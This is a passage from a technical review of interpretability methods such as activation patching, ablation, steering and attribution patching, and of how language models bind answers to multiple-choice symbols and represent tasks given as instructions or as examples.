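| Direction or subspace patching | Only part of an activation vector | Which information in the vector carries the effect? |
| Zero ablation | A component's output, set to zero | Does the model need this component at all? |
| Mean ablation | A component's output, set to its average over many prompts | Does the model need what is specific to this prompt? |
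| Steering | An activation, by adding a fixed vector | Can this vector push the model towards a behaviour? |

Path patching measures effects along single paths. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to tell whether a head affects the output only through a second head, or affects it directly while the second head amplifies or dampens its signal. Changing only the first head's direct connection to the output has an effect only in the latter case.

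Joint patching measures the interaction between two components. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, apply the interaction formula from the previous section to two heads, where u and v are replacement outputs for the earlier and the later head and 0 marks the ordinary output:

contrast = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

Patching one head at a time cannot produce all four runs, because the later head recomputes its output whenever the earlier one changes. Getting Y(u, 0) requires explicitly fixing the later head's output at its ordinary value.

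Kadu and colleagues tested pairs of heads from the names task in GPT-2 small. In a typical run, the contrast was 2.6% of the later head's usual effect, although the largest value within a run was typically 17%. A repeat on 24 new prompts also stayed within the size limits they had set in advance. The test covers only how the two outputs combine, because forcing the later head's output prevents the earlier head from influencing it. These experiments did not change the format, but the same four runs could show whether changing a head that reads the instruction alters the effect of a later head that responds to option labels.

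To patch a subspace, the experimenter chooses a matrix R whose rows are perpendicular directions of length one, and computes

h_new = h_target + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_target)

The vector has the source run's values along the chosen directions and the target run's values along all the others. If R has a single row, this patches one direction. An experimenter could use this method to change only the "answer with a letter" subspace mentioned earlier. Representation fine-tuning, one of the methods in the study by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, uses nearly the same formula but replaces R h_source with a trained function of the current activation. Once trained, it needs no source run. If it succeeds, this shows that the trained directions can control the output, but not that the model normally uses them.

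Ablation needs no second prompt, but the replacement value can be unnatural. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that researchers use zeros, random noise and other values, and have not agreed on a standard practice. Heimersheim and Nanda slightly prefer the mean activation to zero, because zero has no special meaning for most activations.

Zhang and Nanda found that noise can damage the mechanism under study. On normal prompts, the name-copying heads gave the correct name 58% of their attention on average. When they swapped the names, these heads worked the same way, with the roles reversed. When they instead added noise to the repeated name, the heads split their attention between the two names, at 26% and 21%. Restoring a group of earlier heads then gave a recovery of only 0.49, compared with 1.04 for the swapped names. A study of format can avoid this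 problem by using activations the model produces on the second format instead of noise.

In steering, the experimenter usually averages an activation over prompts of each kind and adds the difference, multiplied by some strength α:

h_new = h + α(mean_b − mean_a)

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tried steering strengths from 1 to 10 on different numbers of heads and averaged the success rate over all the settings. Steering Qwen-14B from prose to verse with the difference vector succeeded 28% of the time when they chose the heads by patching and 17% when they chose them at random. When they instead overwrote the heads with the average verse activation, heads chosen by a probe did best, at 45%, compared with 20% for heads chosen by patching. So the heads with the largest indirect effect are not always the best ones to steer. Large strengths can also push activations outside the range that either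 format produces, and success at those strengths is weak evidence about how format ordinarily affects the model.

### Estimating patches from gradients

Testing every connection directly is slow. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components, and each requires its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, using the same kind of first-order approximation as Liu and Chu:

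change in Y ≈ (z_source − z_target) · ∇Y

Here z is a component's activation, and ∇Y is the gradient of Y with respect to z in the target run. Computing this takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, whatever the size of the model. Edge attribution patching applies the same idea to connections between components, multiplying the change in one component's output by the gradient at a later component's input.

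The estimate fails when the output doesn't change linearly with the activation. Suppose Y stays at 0 until an activation exceeds 1, then rises by 1 for each further unit of activation. If the activation is 0 in the target run and 3 in the source run, patching raises Y by 2. But the gradient in the target run is 0, so the estimated effect is 0.

Hanna and colleagues address this with integrated gradients, which average the gradient at several points between the two runs. With five steps in this example, the gradient is 1 at activations of 2.4, 1.8 and 1.2 and zero at 0.6 and 0. The average of 0.6 times the change of 3 gives an estimate of 1.8, close to the true value. In their actual method, EAP-IG, the intermediate points are blends of the two prompts' token vectors. The method still has the alignment problem, because blending requires the prompts to have matching positions.

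Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits found with EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those found with the simpler gradient method, though circuits found with direct patching were sometimes better. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that the simpler method's estimates were only weakly related to the actual effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large.

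Approximate scores can still rank components usefully. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that heads chosen by attribution patching worked about as well for steering as heads chosen by direct patching. However, their prompts differed by one token. Larger format changes move activations further apart, which generally makes attribution patching's linear estimate less reliable. The blog post *Attribution Patching*, which introduced the method, recommends it for exploration and generating hypotheses. For format effects, that would mean using gradients to shortlist components and then patching those components directly.

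In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) average gradients over several paraphrases of each prompt instead of using paired prompts. They then look for directions that the prompts share and rank components by their contribution to those directions. On the names task, the ten highest-ranked heads in GPT-2 small all belonged to the known circuit. Averaging over paraphrases removes variation due to wording, so the method can help find components that perform a task in any format, but it would tend to discard those that carry a format effect.

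### Logits or probabilities

Logit differences make effects more nearly additive, and they can also reveal components that make the correct answer less likely. GPT-2 small has two heads that do this when the answer is a name. Zhang and Nanda restored each head in prompts with exchanged names, where the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so a head could lower it by at most 0.03. One of the two lowered it by 0.022, which was too little for their test to detect. They detected both heads when they used logit differences instead.

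Probabilities also exaggerate changes near a tipping point. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts. Accuracy is cruder still, since a patch that almost changes the answer scores the same as one that has no effect. Accuracy is more useful for confirming that a whole set of components reproduces the behaviour.

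The logit difference can also mislead when the target run strongly favours a wrong answer, because a patch that only damages the model can lower that answer's logit and make the difference look better. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately.

When one format uses letters and the other numerals, a single logit difference cannot distinguish a change of label from a change of answer, so the experimenter can measure several. If Sydney is option A or 1 and Canberra is option B or 2, the logit for "2" minus the logit for "B" measures the preference for numerals. "B" minus "A" and "2" minus "1" measure the preference for Canberra over Sydney within each set of labels. A patch that carries only the label style should change the first difference and leave the other two roughly unchanged.

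### Controls

The simplest control is to steer random heads. In Qwen-14B, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues reduced sycophancy 78% of the time by steering heads chosen by patching and 64% of the time by steering random heads, so most of the 78% has little to do with which heads they chose. On a task that induced refusals, the rates were 46% with the chosen heads and 25% with random ones.

Control heads should come from layers similar to those of the heads being tested. Kadu and colleagues used controls from layers 0–3 of GPT-2 small, while the earlier heads in their published pairs were in layers 7 and 8. Depth alone could have caused a difference between the two groups. Many of the control effects were also too small to separate from rounding error, and the researchers left the comparison unresolved.

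Shuffling the source tests whether its arrangement matters. Chen put the vectors of successful prefixes in random order, and also tried random vectors of the same size. The average shift towards the target answer at the final layer was:

| Model | Learned prefix | Same vectors, shuffled | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.6 | 4.0 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.4 | 16.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 18.3 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

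In Gemma the order of the vectors is essential, while in Qwen3-8B it makes little difference. Random vectors alone would have hidden this contrast.

Chen also made the random control harder to beat by allowing similar selection among random prefixes. Of 1,000 random prefixes for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the 20 that worked best on development questions changed only 2% of the targeted answers on new questions in one task and 14% in the other. A much simpler control, adding 2 to the target answer's score with no prefix, came closer to the learned prefixes, changing 75% and 78% of the answers. A high rate of changed answers could therefore come from a general preference for one answer.

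A patch between two formats of the same question needs a further control, because the copied activation may carry the source run's answer as well as its format. Suppose the correct answer is "B", and the model gives it when the options are written as "A. Sydney" but not as "(A) Sydney". A late activation from the first run could restore the answer because it already encodes "B". Taking the source activation from a different question in the first format, one whose correct answer is "D", would separate the two possibilities. The model should then move towards "B" if the patch carries only the format, and towards "D" if it carries the source answer. ORION's mismatched stories and requests allow the same kind of distinction.

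As a control, researchers can patch in an activation from an unrelated task, such as translation. If this raises the recovery score as much as patching in the activation from the other format, the original effect probably comes from disrupting the model rather than transferring information about format.

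## How models answer in multiple-choice format

To answer a multiple-choice prompt, a model has to both choose an option and output that option's symbol, such as "B" for Canberra. Researchers call the second step symbol binding, and a model can fail at it even when it can give the right answer in words.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, found signs of this in Chinchilla, a family of Google DeepMind models. They tested three sizes on MMLU and scored each model twice, once by the answer letter and once by the answer text. Random guessing would score 25%.

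| Parameters | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The mid-sized model could use some of its knowledge when scored on the answer text, but almost none when it had to pick a letter. Only the largest model beat chance on a simpler test, which required giving the letter of the option that repeated a word from the question.

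In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) built a similar test from colours. A typical item is "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four colours to choose from. Every model they tested got every item right when it could reply with the colour instead of a letter, so errors on the lettered version come from the format. They also tested saved copies of Olmo 7B, an open model, from different points in its training. Between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, the model's accuracy on the lettered version rose from near chance to near 100%, though the model still did poorly on harder benchmarks. So symbol binding can appear fairly suddenly, and separately from the knowledge that a benchmark is supposed to measure.

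### Correct letter heads

Lieberum and colleagues were the first to look for the components that a very large model uses to answer multiple-choice questions. They studied Chinchilla 70B, which has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. On six MMLU topics where the model did well, they calculated how much each head and MLP layer directly added to the logit of the correct letter, compared with the average for all four letters. Forty-five components, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, supplied 80% of the positive contributions. When they replaced the activations of all 45 with those from a question with a different answer, the model mostly gave that question's letter.

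Some of these heads attended from the last token to the letter of the correct option and raised that letter's logit. Lieberum and colleagues named them correct letter heads. Others always attended to the same letter or spread their attention evenly over all four letters.

The correct letter heads attend to the letters, not to the answer texts. In "(B) Canberra", the letter comes before the text, and a transformer can't pass information backwards. The vector at "B" may contain information about option A, but it can't contain any about whether Canberra is correct, so the heads need to get that information from somewhere else. Lieberum and colleagues found a likely source in heads they called content gatherers, which attend from the last token to the text of the correct option. The most important one is in layer 24, and most of its effect on the answer passes through the correct letter heads.

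The researchers examined query and key vectors to find out how a correct letter head selects its letter. The head computes a query at the last token and a key at every token it can attend to, and it attends most where the dot product of the two is largest. After subtracting the average query and key, the researchers could compress both to three dimensions without hurting the head's performance. In this space, the keys for A, B, C and D sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and when the answer is "B", the query points roughly towards the "B" corner.

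They guessed that the three dimensions encode something like "second item in a list", which would work for any set of labels. This was only partly right, because some of the encoding is specific to the labels A, B, C and D. Replacing the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference. But with random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss (the model's prediction error). With numerals, the model did the task poorly and the heads did not seem to contribute at all.

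### Where the choice reaches the last token

Chinchilla's weights are not public, but Wiegreffe and colleagues studied three open models (Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B). They wrote 12 versions of every item by placing the correct option in each of the four positions with each of three symbol sets (A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4). Most prompts also included three worked examples with the same symbols.

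In the basic experiment, the source and target runs had the same question and symbols, but the correct option was in a different position. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time, using only items that the model answered correctly in both versions. Because the text of the correct answer was the same in both runs, they could test at which layer the last token's vector starts to determine which letter the model outputs.

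In Olmo, which has 32 layers, copying the vector before layer 24 left the predicted letter unchanged on the colour task, while copying it at layer 24 or later switched the prediction to the source run's letter. A patch of the whole residual stream carries everything computed so far, but the abrupt change suggests that the decisive information arrives at layer 24. Patching smaller parts supports this, because the effect came from layer 24's attention output, and almost entirely from a single head. Layer 24 was also the key layer on HellaSwag, a harder test of choosing how a description continues, with small effects from layers 22 and 23. The other two models have different key layers.

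Wiegreffe and colleagues also used vocabulary projection, which multiplies the vectors from intermediate layers by the model's final matrix to show which tokens would score highest if the computation stopped there. In Olmo, the correct letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29, after layer 24. MLP layers raised the scores of all four letters together, while attention heads separated the correct letter from the rest. Projection does not intervene on the model, and it misses information stored in a form that the final matrix can't decode. That would explain why patching detects the choice a few layers earlier.

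Answering with the unusual symbols Q/Z/R/X involved a further step. Olmo's intermediate vectors first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, even though none of these was an option in the prompt, then abruptly switched to the correct unusual letter at layer 29. Qwen 2.5 made the same switch at layer 23 of 28. Patching results were consistent with these projections, since vectors copied from a Q/Z/R/X prompt into an Olmo run made the new symbol the clear top answer only from layer 29. With 1/2/3/4, the scores for A to D stayed negligible.

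One comparison changes little besides the format. Wiegreffe and colleagues copied vectors from an A/B/C/D prompt into a 1/2/3/4 prompt, with the correct option in the same position in both. The key layer was 29 rather than 24. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the answer and layer 29 the symbol found there. If so, a patch at layer 24 has no effect in this comparison because the answer is in the same position in both runs.

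### Position first, then symbol

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, tested this two-step account more directly. For multiple choice, it proposes a small program that the model might be running, which finds the position of the correct option, a number from 1 to 4, and then looks up the symbol at that position.

Patching the two steps should produce different answers when the source and target prompts differ in both the correct option's position and the symbols. For example, the target prompt might use A to D with the fourth option correct, while the source prompt uses Q, R, S and T with the second option correct. A patch that carries the position should make the model answer "B", the second symbol in the target prompt, while a patch that carries the symbol should make it answer "R".

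A whole vector contains both kinds of information, so the benchmark also looks for a subspace that contains only the position. Its most successful method, distributed alignment search, trains the matrix R in the subspace-patching formula from the previous section until patches produce the answers the program predicts. For position, the subspace has 16 dimensions. The score is the percentage of patches after which the model gives the predicted answer. For position on the colour questions, the results were:

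| Model | Trained subspace, best layer | Trained subspace, average layer | Whole vector, best layer | Whole vector, average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 93 | 77 | 77 | 44 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 91 | 77 | 68 | 46 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 100 | 78 | 99 | 49 |

On real school science questions, the best layers scored 88 in Gemma and 84 in Llama. So these models contain a representation of the answer's position that researchers can change separately from the symbol.

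The scores overstate the case a little. They average over several kinds of prompt pair, including pairs where only the position differs and both steps predict the same letter. The benchmark also leaves out questions that the model got wrong, so the results describe only successful symbol binding. In addition, the search trains the subspace to produce the predicted answers, though the test prompts are new. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a follow-up competition, reports that nonlinear methods did substantially better at locating such variables, so a linear subspace may not fully capture the position.

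Mueller and colleagues could isolate the correct option's position in Gemma, first at that option's letter in the middle layers and then at the last token. The letter's vector can't yet encode that the option is correct, so the patch there probably changes the encoding of the letter's own place in the list, which later tokens use when they refer back to the letter.

### An early winner and a late symbol

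Experiments at the last token can't show whether the model had already selected an option earlier in the prompt. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) therefore examines the line breaks after the options and the closing words "Answer: (". It uses Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with science questions and a version of the colour task that gives the colour directly ("This object is white") instead of naming a familiar object.

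They first trained a probe to predict, from the vector at the line break after an option, whether that option was correct. It worked well from the middle layers onwards. A probe trained on the science questions also separated correct from incorrect colours perfectly in the middle and late layers, so it did not rely only on features specific to science questions.

A second probe was trained to identify the winner among all four options. Wong and colleagues tested whether it relied on position or letter by shuffling the letters while keeping the texts in order, without retraining the probe.

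| Where the probe reads | Predicting the winner's position | Predicting the winner's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option | Strong in the middle layers | Fails in all layers |
| "Answer: (" | Fails close to the output | Near-perfect in late layers |

So the chosen option's position can be decoded as soon as the model has processed the last option, but its letter only near the answer. Wong and colleagues conclude that the model first chooses an option by its content and later links it to its letter. Because a probe shows only that information is present, they also patched the vectors.

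The researchers made two kinds of prompt pair, one in which the correct option swaps letters with another option and one in which it swaps texts. They then copied vectors between runs at the line breaks after the two affected options, matching the options either by text or by letter. They either changed each vector only along the probe's single direction or replaced the whole vector. The table gives the recovery scores, computed only from the logit of the source run's answer.

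| Model | What was swapped | One direction, matched by text | One direction, matched by letter | Whole vector, matched by text | Whole vector, matched by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Letters | −0.01 | 0.87 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Texts | −0.28 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | Letters | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | Texts | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

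With one direction, matching by letter works far better in both models. Wong and colleagues take this as evidence that the feature is tied to the symbol, but a simpler explanation is that it marks whichever option is correct. Suppose white is correct, and the source prompt has "(A) white (B) grey" while the target prompt has "(B) white (A) grey". Matching by text copies the mark of correctness from white to white, which already has it, so nothing should change. Matching by letter copies the mark onto grey, which has the letter A in the target prompt, and this pushes the model towards "A". The same argument applies when the texts swap. These scores are good evidence that the model uses the marks, especially in Llama, but they don't show that the marks belong to letters.

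When the texts were swapped, matching whole vectors by text scored higher than matching them by letter in Llama (0.70 against 0.18) but lower in Qwen (0.71 against 0.91). Wong and colleagues' general statement that matching by text gives substantially higher scores therefore holds for only one of the two models, and they later acknowledge that the models seem to store options differently. Shuffling the letters also substantially rearranged the vectors at the letters themselves in Qwen, whereas in Llama those vectors depended more on the order of the options in the list.

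Copying whole vectors also works when the letters swap and the options are matched by text, with scores of 1.02 and 0.76. In that case, the copied vector comes from an option with the same text, list position and correctness but a different letter. The vector after an option therefore seems to contain the option's letter as well, and later layers use it. Some of the binding may already be in place before the model reaches "Answer:", with the model selecting one of the four letters late.

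The early winner signal had little effect on the answer. When Wong and colleagues patched the directions used by the four-way probe, recovery was negligible at the line break after the last option and at the word "Answer". It rose at the colon and then sharply at the final bracket, where it sometimes exceeded 1. The test with swapped texts is the informative one here, because when only the letters swap, the winning position is the same in both prompts and copying it could not change the answer.

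The model can contain the winner this early without using it, because a vector before the last token matters only if an attention head reads it, and the heads may get the information elsewhere. When Wong and colleagues patched the summary after the last option, the marks after the individual options were still there, so heads could have read those instead. Chinchilla's content gatherers would also fit this explanation, because they attend directly to the correct option's text. Alternatively, heads may read the summary along directions that the probe did not find. A high score at the final bracket is much less surprising, because the information no longer has to move to another token.

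The causal evidence is therefore stronger for marks after individual options than for an early commitment to one option. The evidence also comes from two fairly small models and a single prompt template.

### Preferences for letters and for sets of symbols

Errors in symbol binding can show up as a preference for certain letters, as answers that change with the order of the options, or as accuracy that depends on which symbols label the options. Studies often combine the first two in one bias score. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) shows how to separate them.

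They ask each question several times and rotate the options so that every text appears once under every letter. If the model sticks with one text, its answers fall once on each letter, and only questions where the chosen text changes can make the totals uneven. Let F be the share of questions whose answer changes, K the number of options, and g(r) the share of answers to those questions that fall on letter r. The share of all answers on letter r is then

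f(r) = (1 − F)/K + F · g(r)

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives f(r) − 1/K = F · (g(r) − 1/K), and so

standard deviation of f = F × standard deviation of g

In an invented example, one model changes its answer on 40% of questions, and those answers split 40/20/20/20 over the four letters. A second model changes its answer on only 10%, but those answers split 85/5/5/5. Both choose "A" 31% of the time and get the same bias score, though the first is mostly unstable and the second strongly prefers "A".

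Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, the share of answers that changed when the options were reordered fell as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95). Answers also changed more often when the two leading options had similar probabilities. How unevenly the changing answers were spread across letters instead followed the model's general preference for certain letters, and dividing out that preference mainly reduced this unevenness. Combining the answers from one order and its reverse removed about a third of the changing answers, partly because the model then settled on the same wrong option each time. Ok and colleagues did not intervene on internal components, but their results suggest that an attention head that favours "A" and uncertainty between two options need separate explanations.

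Some effects of the symbols start in the tokenizer, before the first layer. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on questions about images in 48 formats, controlling for the order of the options. Some tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so "A" is never a token of its own. Models with such tokenizers often did worse in the affected formats. Gemma-3's tokenizer always kept the symbol separate, and its accuracy varied least. This evidence comes only from comparing models, which differ in many other ways.

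Yang, Jian and Li (2025), in *Option Symbol Matters*, studied sets of symbols in text-only models. These are some of their accuracy figures (in %) for RACE-Middle, a reading test for middle-school students:

| Model | A–D | i–iv | 1–4 | x1–x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 46.9 | 26.0 | 39.1 | 49.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.4 | 54.5 | 79.3 | 79.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 78.5 | 65.7 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 83.8 | 80.1 | 82.9 | 84.5 |

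The largest gap in the study is 25.9 points, for Mistral-7B. It comes entirely from Roman numerals, since Mistral's other three scores are within 1.4 points of each other. The gap is much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model.

### Does attention to symbols cause the bias?

To find the heads responsible, Yang and colleagues used path patching on pairs of prompts that differed only in their symbols. They replaced one head's activation at a time, held the others at their original values, and measured

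effect = (logit_patched − logit_original) / (logit_original − logit_changed)

Here "original" and "changed" are the ordinary runs with the two sets of symbols. The effect is the recovery score from the previous section with its sign reversed, so an effect of −0.04 means that the patch moved the logit 4% of the way to its value under the other symbols. Yang and colleagues averaged the effect over many questions and called heads with an average below −0.04 the key heads. In LLaMA2-7B, almost all of them were in layers 15 to 25. The two strongest attended mainly to the option symbols, while heads with weaker effects spread their attention over the question and the answer texts.

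Yang and colleagues propose that the key heads focus too narrowly on the symbols, which makes the model overly sensitive to them, but their measure would probably pick out such heads even in a model with no bias. When the symbols change from A–D to i–iv, the correct output changes from, say, "B" to "ii". Any head that copies the correct symbol to the output must behave differently, and replacing its activation lowers the logit for "B". The measure therefore finds heads that carry the identity of the symbol, but it doesn't show whether they also cause the loss of accuracy. Correct letter heads attend to symbols in the same way, and they help Chinchilla answer correctly.

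Yang and colleagues also tested the explanation by changing the 32 highest-ranked heads in LLaMA2-7B. They set the heads' activations to zero, replaced the activations with their averages, or applied their own correction, CEDE. The first three columns below give the gap in percentage points between the best and worst set of symbols. The last column gives the average accuracy over all four sets and three benchmarks, calculated from their results.

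| Intervention | Gap on MMLU | Gap on RACE-Middle | Gap on RACE-High | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 23.5 | 14.0 | 36.6% |
| Set to zero | 6.3 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 37.8% |
| Set to average | 9.7 | 15.3 | 11.0 | 36.0% |
| CEDE | 3.7 | 11.9 | 10.2 | 39.8% |

Zeroing these heads raised average accuracy by 1.2 points. Yang and colleagues treat this slight gain as evidence that the heads cause the bias, because removing useful heads usually lowers accuracy, but they also describe the result once as an overall decline. The entire gain came from Roman numerals, where the model started near chance and improved by 4 to 10 points. On the other three sets of symbols, accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points. With the letters A to D, it fell by 2.0 points on MMLU and 3.3 on RACE-Middle and rose by 1.4 on RACE-High. Zeroing therefore removed something that often helps with letters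 as well as something that interferes with Roman numerals.

CEDE starts from the assumption that a head's activation v is the sum of a bias and an answer signal. The answer signals should cancel out over many questions, which would leave the bias as the average activation. CEDE then pushes each activation away from that average:

v_new = v + α · w · (v − v_average)

The weight w is larger for heads with a larger measured effect, and α is 20. CEDE gave the highest average accuracy of the three interventions and the smallest gap on MMLU. On RACE-Middle, setting the heads to zero narrowed the gap slightly more than CEDE did.

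CEDE's success is better evidence of how to reduce the bias than of what causes it. Besides any bias, the average activation includes whatever else the prompts have in common, such as the instruction to answer with a symbol. The weights average 1 over the 32 heads, so a typical head's deviation from its average becomes 21 times as large. Such activations are probably far outside the model's normal range. Yang and colleagues also changed the same 32 heads in every comparison and did not use randomly chosen heads as a control.

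One observation from Chinchilla suggests the opposite problem, too little attention to the option symbols rather than too much. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced the letters with numerals, the model failed and its correct letter heads barely attended to the numerals, though the information needed to copy them seemed intact. They describe this as anecdotal, and they also had to reword the prompt. Rosenthal and colleagues likewise report that the set of symbols affects how reliably attention picks out an option in models that process images.

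The evidence therefore better supports attention to symbols as a normal part of answering in this format than as the cause of the bias. The bias could arise when the heads fail to match an unfamiliar symbol to its place in the list, or in the late conversion from position to symbol that Wiegreffe and colleagues observed. A more direct test would be to take questions that a model gets right with A to D but wrong with i to iv, and copy the important heads' queries from the A to D run into the i to iv run. If this raised the logit for "ii" relative to "i", "iii" and "iv" whenever the second option was correct, poor matching in those heads would explain at least part of the lost accuracy.

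## Whether instructions, examples and multiple-choice prompts use the same components

Only prompts with labelled options require symbol binding, but every format has to convey the task. A model has to infer that it should name a capital whether the prompt contains an instruction, a few worked examples or four cities to choose from. If the model represents the task the same way in every format, a format might do badly because it activates that representation too weakly. If each format uses its own components, the cause of a performance gap could be different for every pair of formats. Researchers disagree about which is closer to the truth, partly because they look for different kinds of attention head.

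### How to extract a function vector

Most of this work builds on Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. A function vector is the summed average output of a few attention heads, and adding it to a model's activations makes the model perform a task. The procedure for finding one is:

1. Write prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as "France: Paris", followed by a new query. Keep the prompts for which the model ranks the correct answer first.
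2. Record each head's output at the last token and average it over the prompts for that task.
3. Make an uninformative version of each prompt by shuffling the answers in the examples, so that France might go with Tokyo and Japan with Paris.
4. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 2, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
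5. Repeat for every head, average over prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the largest effects.
6. For each task, add up the average outputs of these heads. The sum is the function vector.

The measurement in step 4 is the head's causal indirect effect:

CIE(h) = P(y | shuffled prompt, with h set to its task average) − P(y | shuffled prompt)

Here h is the head and y is the correct answer. In the terms used earlier, this is a restoring patch with an averaged source. The shuffled prompt keeps the layout, the number of examples and the kind of word that counts as an answer. It removes only the relation between inputs and answers, so the CIE measures how much task information a head contributes within one format, not the indirect effect of changing the format. To study format, researchers have to repeat the procedure in several formats and compare the resulting heads and vectors.

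Todd and colleagues kept 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. They added the function vector at the last token, in a layer about a third of the way up the model. The table shows average accuracy (in %) over six tasks, such as giving antonyms and translating into French, counting only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples.

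| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples plus vector | Query alone | Query alone plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

Accuracy with shuffled examples starts fairly high because wrong answers can still reveal the task. For example, a list of English words paired with the wrong French ones suggests translation. The choice of heads matters too. When the researchers averaged GPT-J's whole residual stream at one layer and added that instead, accuracy on the query alone reached only 9.5%.

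The vectors also worked in prompts with quite different formats. Todd and colleagues tried 20 other templates with new prefixes and separators, and the vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy from 6% to 40% on prompts containing only the query. The antonym vector made GPT-J complete "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with an antonym 68% of the time, up from 0.3%. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, removed attention heads from 12 models and found that learning from examples depends mainly on the heads that supply function vectors.

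These results suggest that a function vector represents a task independently of how the prompt presents it. But the vectors all came from worked examples, so inserting them into other prompts shows that the model can use them there, not that it would have produced the same vectors from an instruction.

### An instruction that says nothing about the task

To extract a function vector from instructions, researchers need an uninformative instruction, and it isn't obvious how to write one. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, as a prompt with examples does. Scrambling the words of "Provide the capital city" would leave "capital" in the prompt, and deleting the instruction would shorten the prompt and change the position of every later token.

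In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) built three substitutes for the real instruction. Each is roughly as long as the instruction, and the model assigns it about the same probability. The examples below replace "Create an opposing term".

| Substitute | How the researchers made it | Example |
|---|---|---|
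| Random tokens | They sampled one token at a time, matching the probability of each token in the instruction | cabbage(path_info === |
| Real text | They took a fragment of a Wikipedia article | The adult cattle egret |
| Another task's instruction | They took an instruction written for a different task | Provide the plural version |

The three substitutes remove different information. Another task's instruction still signals that there is a task, so comparing against it should pick out heads that carry information about which task it is. Random tokens and encyclopaedia text remove that signal too. All three gave broadly similar lists of heads, and Davidson and colleagues averaged the scores over them.

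The researchers studied 50 tasks in 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A larger model wrote the instructions after seeing examples of each task, and the researchers used the five that worked best. Instruction vectors raised accuracy on prompts containing only the query from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. This surprised the researchers, who had expected such varied instructions to produce representations too diffuse for a few attention heads to carry.

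Davidson and colleagues then compared the 20 highest-scoring heads for instructions with the 20 highest for examples. The two lists shared 7 heads in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, and only 4 in both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They conclude that instructions and examples use different, partly overlapping mechanisms. The overlap is small but much larger than chance would produce, since two random lists of 20 would share an average of 0.6 heads in the 3B model (672 heads) and 0.4 in the 8B model (1,024 heads).

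Comparing only the top 20 heads may also exaggerate the difference between the two formats. In these four models, the average score of the top example heads was 2.2 to 4.8 times that of the top instruction heads, and Davidson and colleagues describe the effect of instructions as more diffuse. When many heads have similar scores, small differences decide which ones make the top 20, so a head could matter in both formats and still miss one of the lists.

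### Mixing heads and vectors

Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors from heads chosen with one format and average activations recorded in the other. All of these worked less well than vectors that used the same format for both. The loss was usually smaller with instruction heads and example activations than with example heads and instruction activations.

To explain this asymmetry, they measured how much each list of heads raises the probability of the correct answer in both formats. The averages per head, in percentage points, are:

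| Model | Example heads, tested on examples | Instruction heads, tested on examples | Instruction heads, tested on instructions | Example heads, tested on instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

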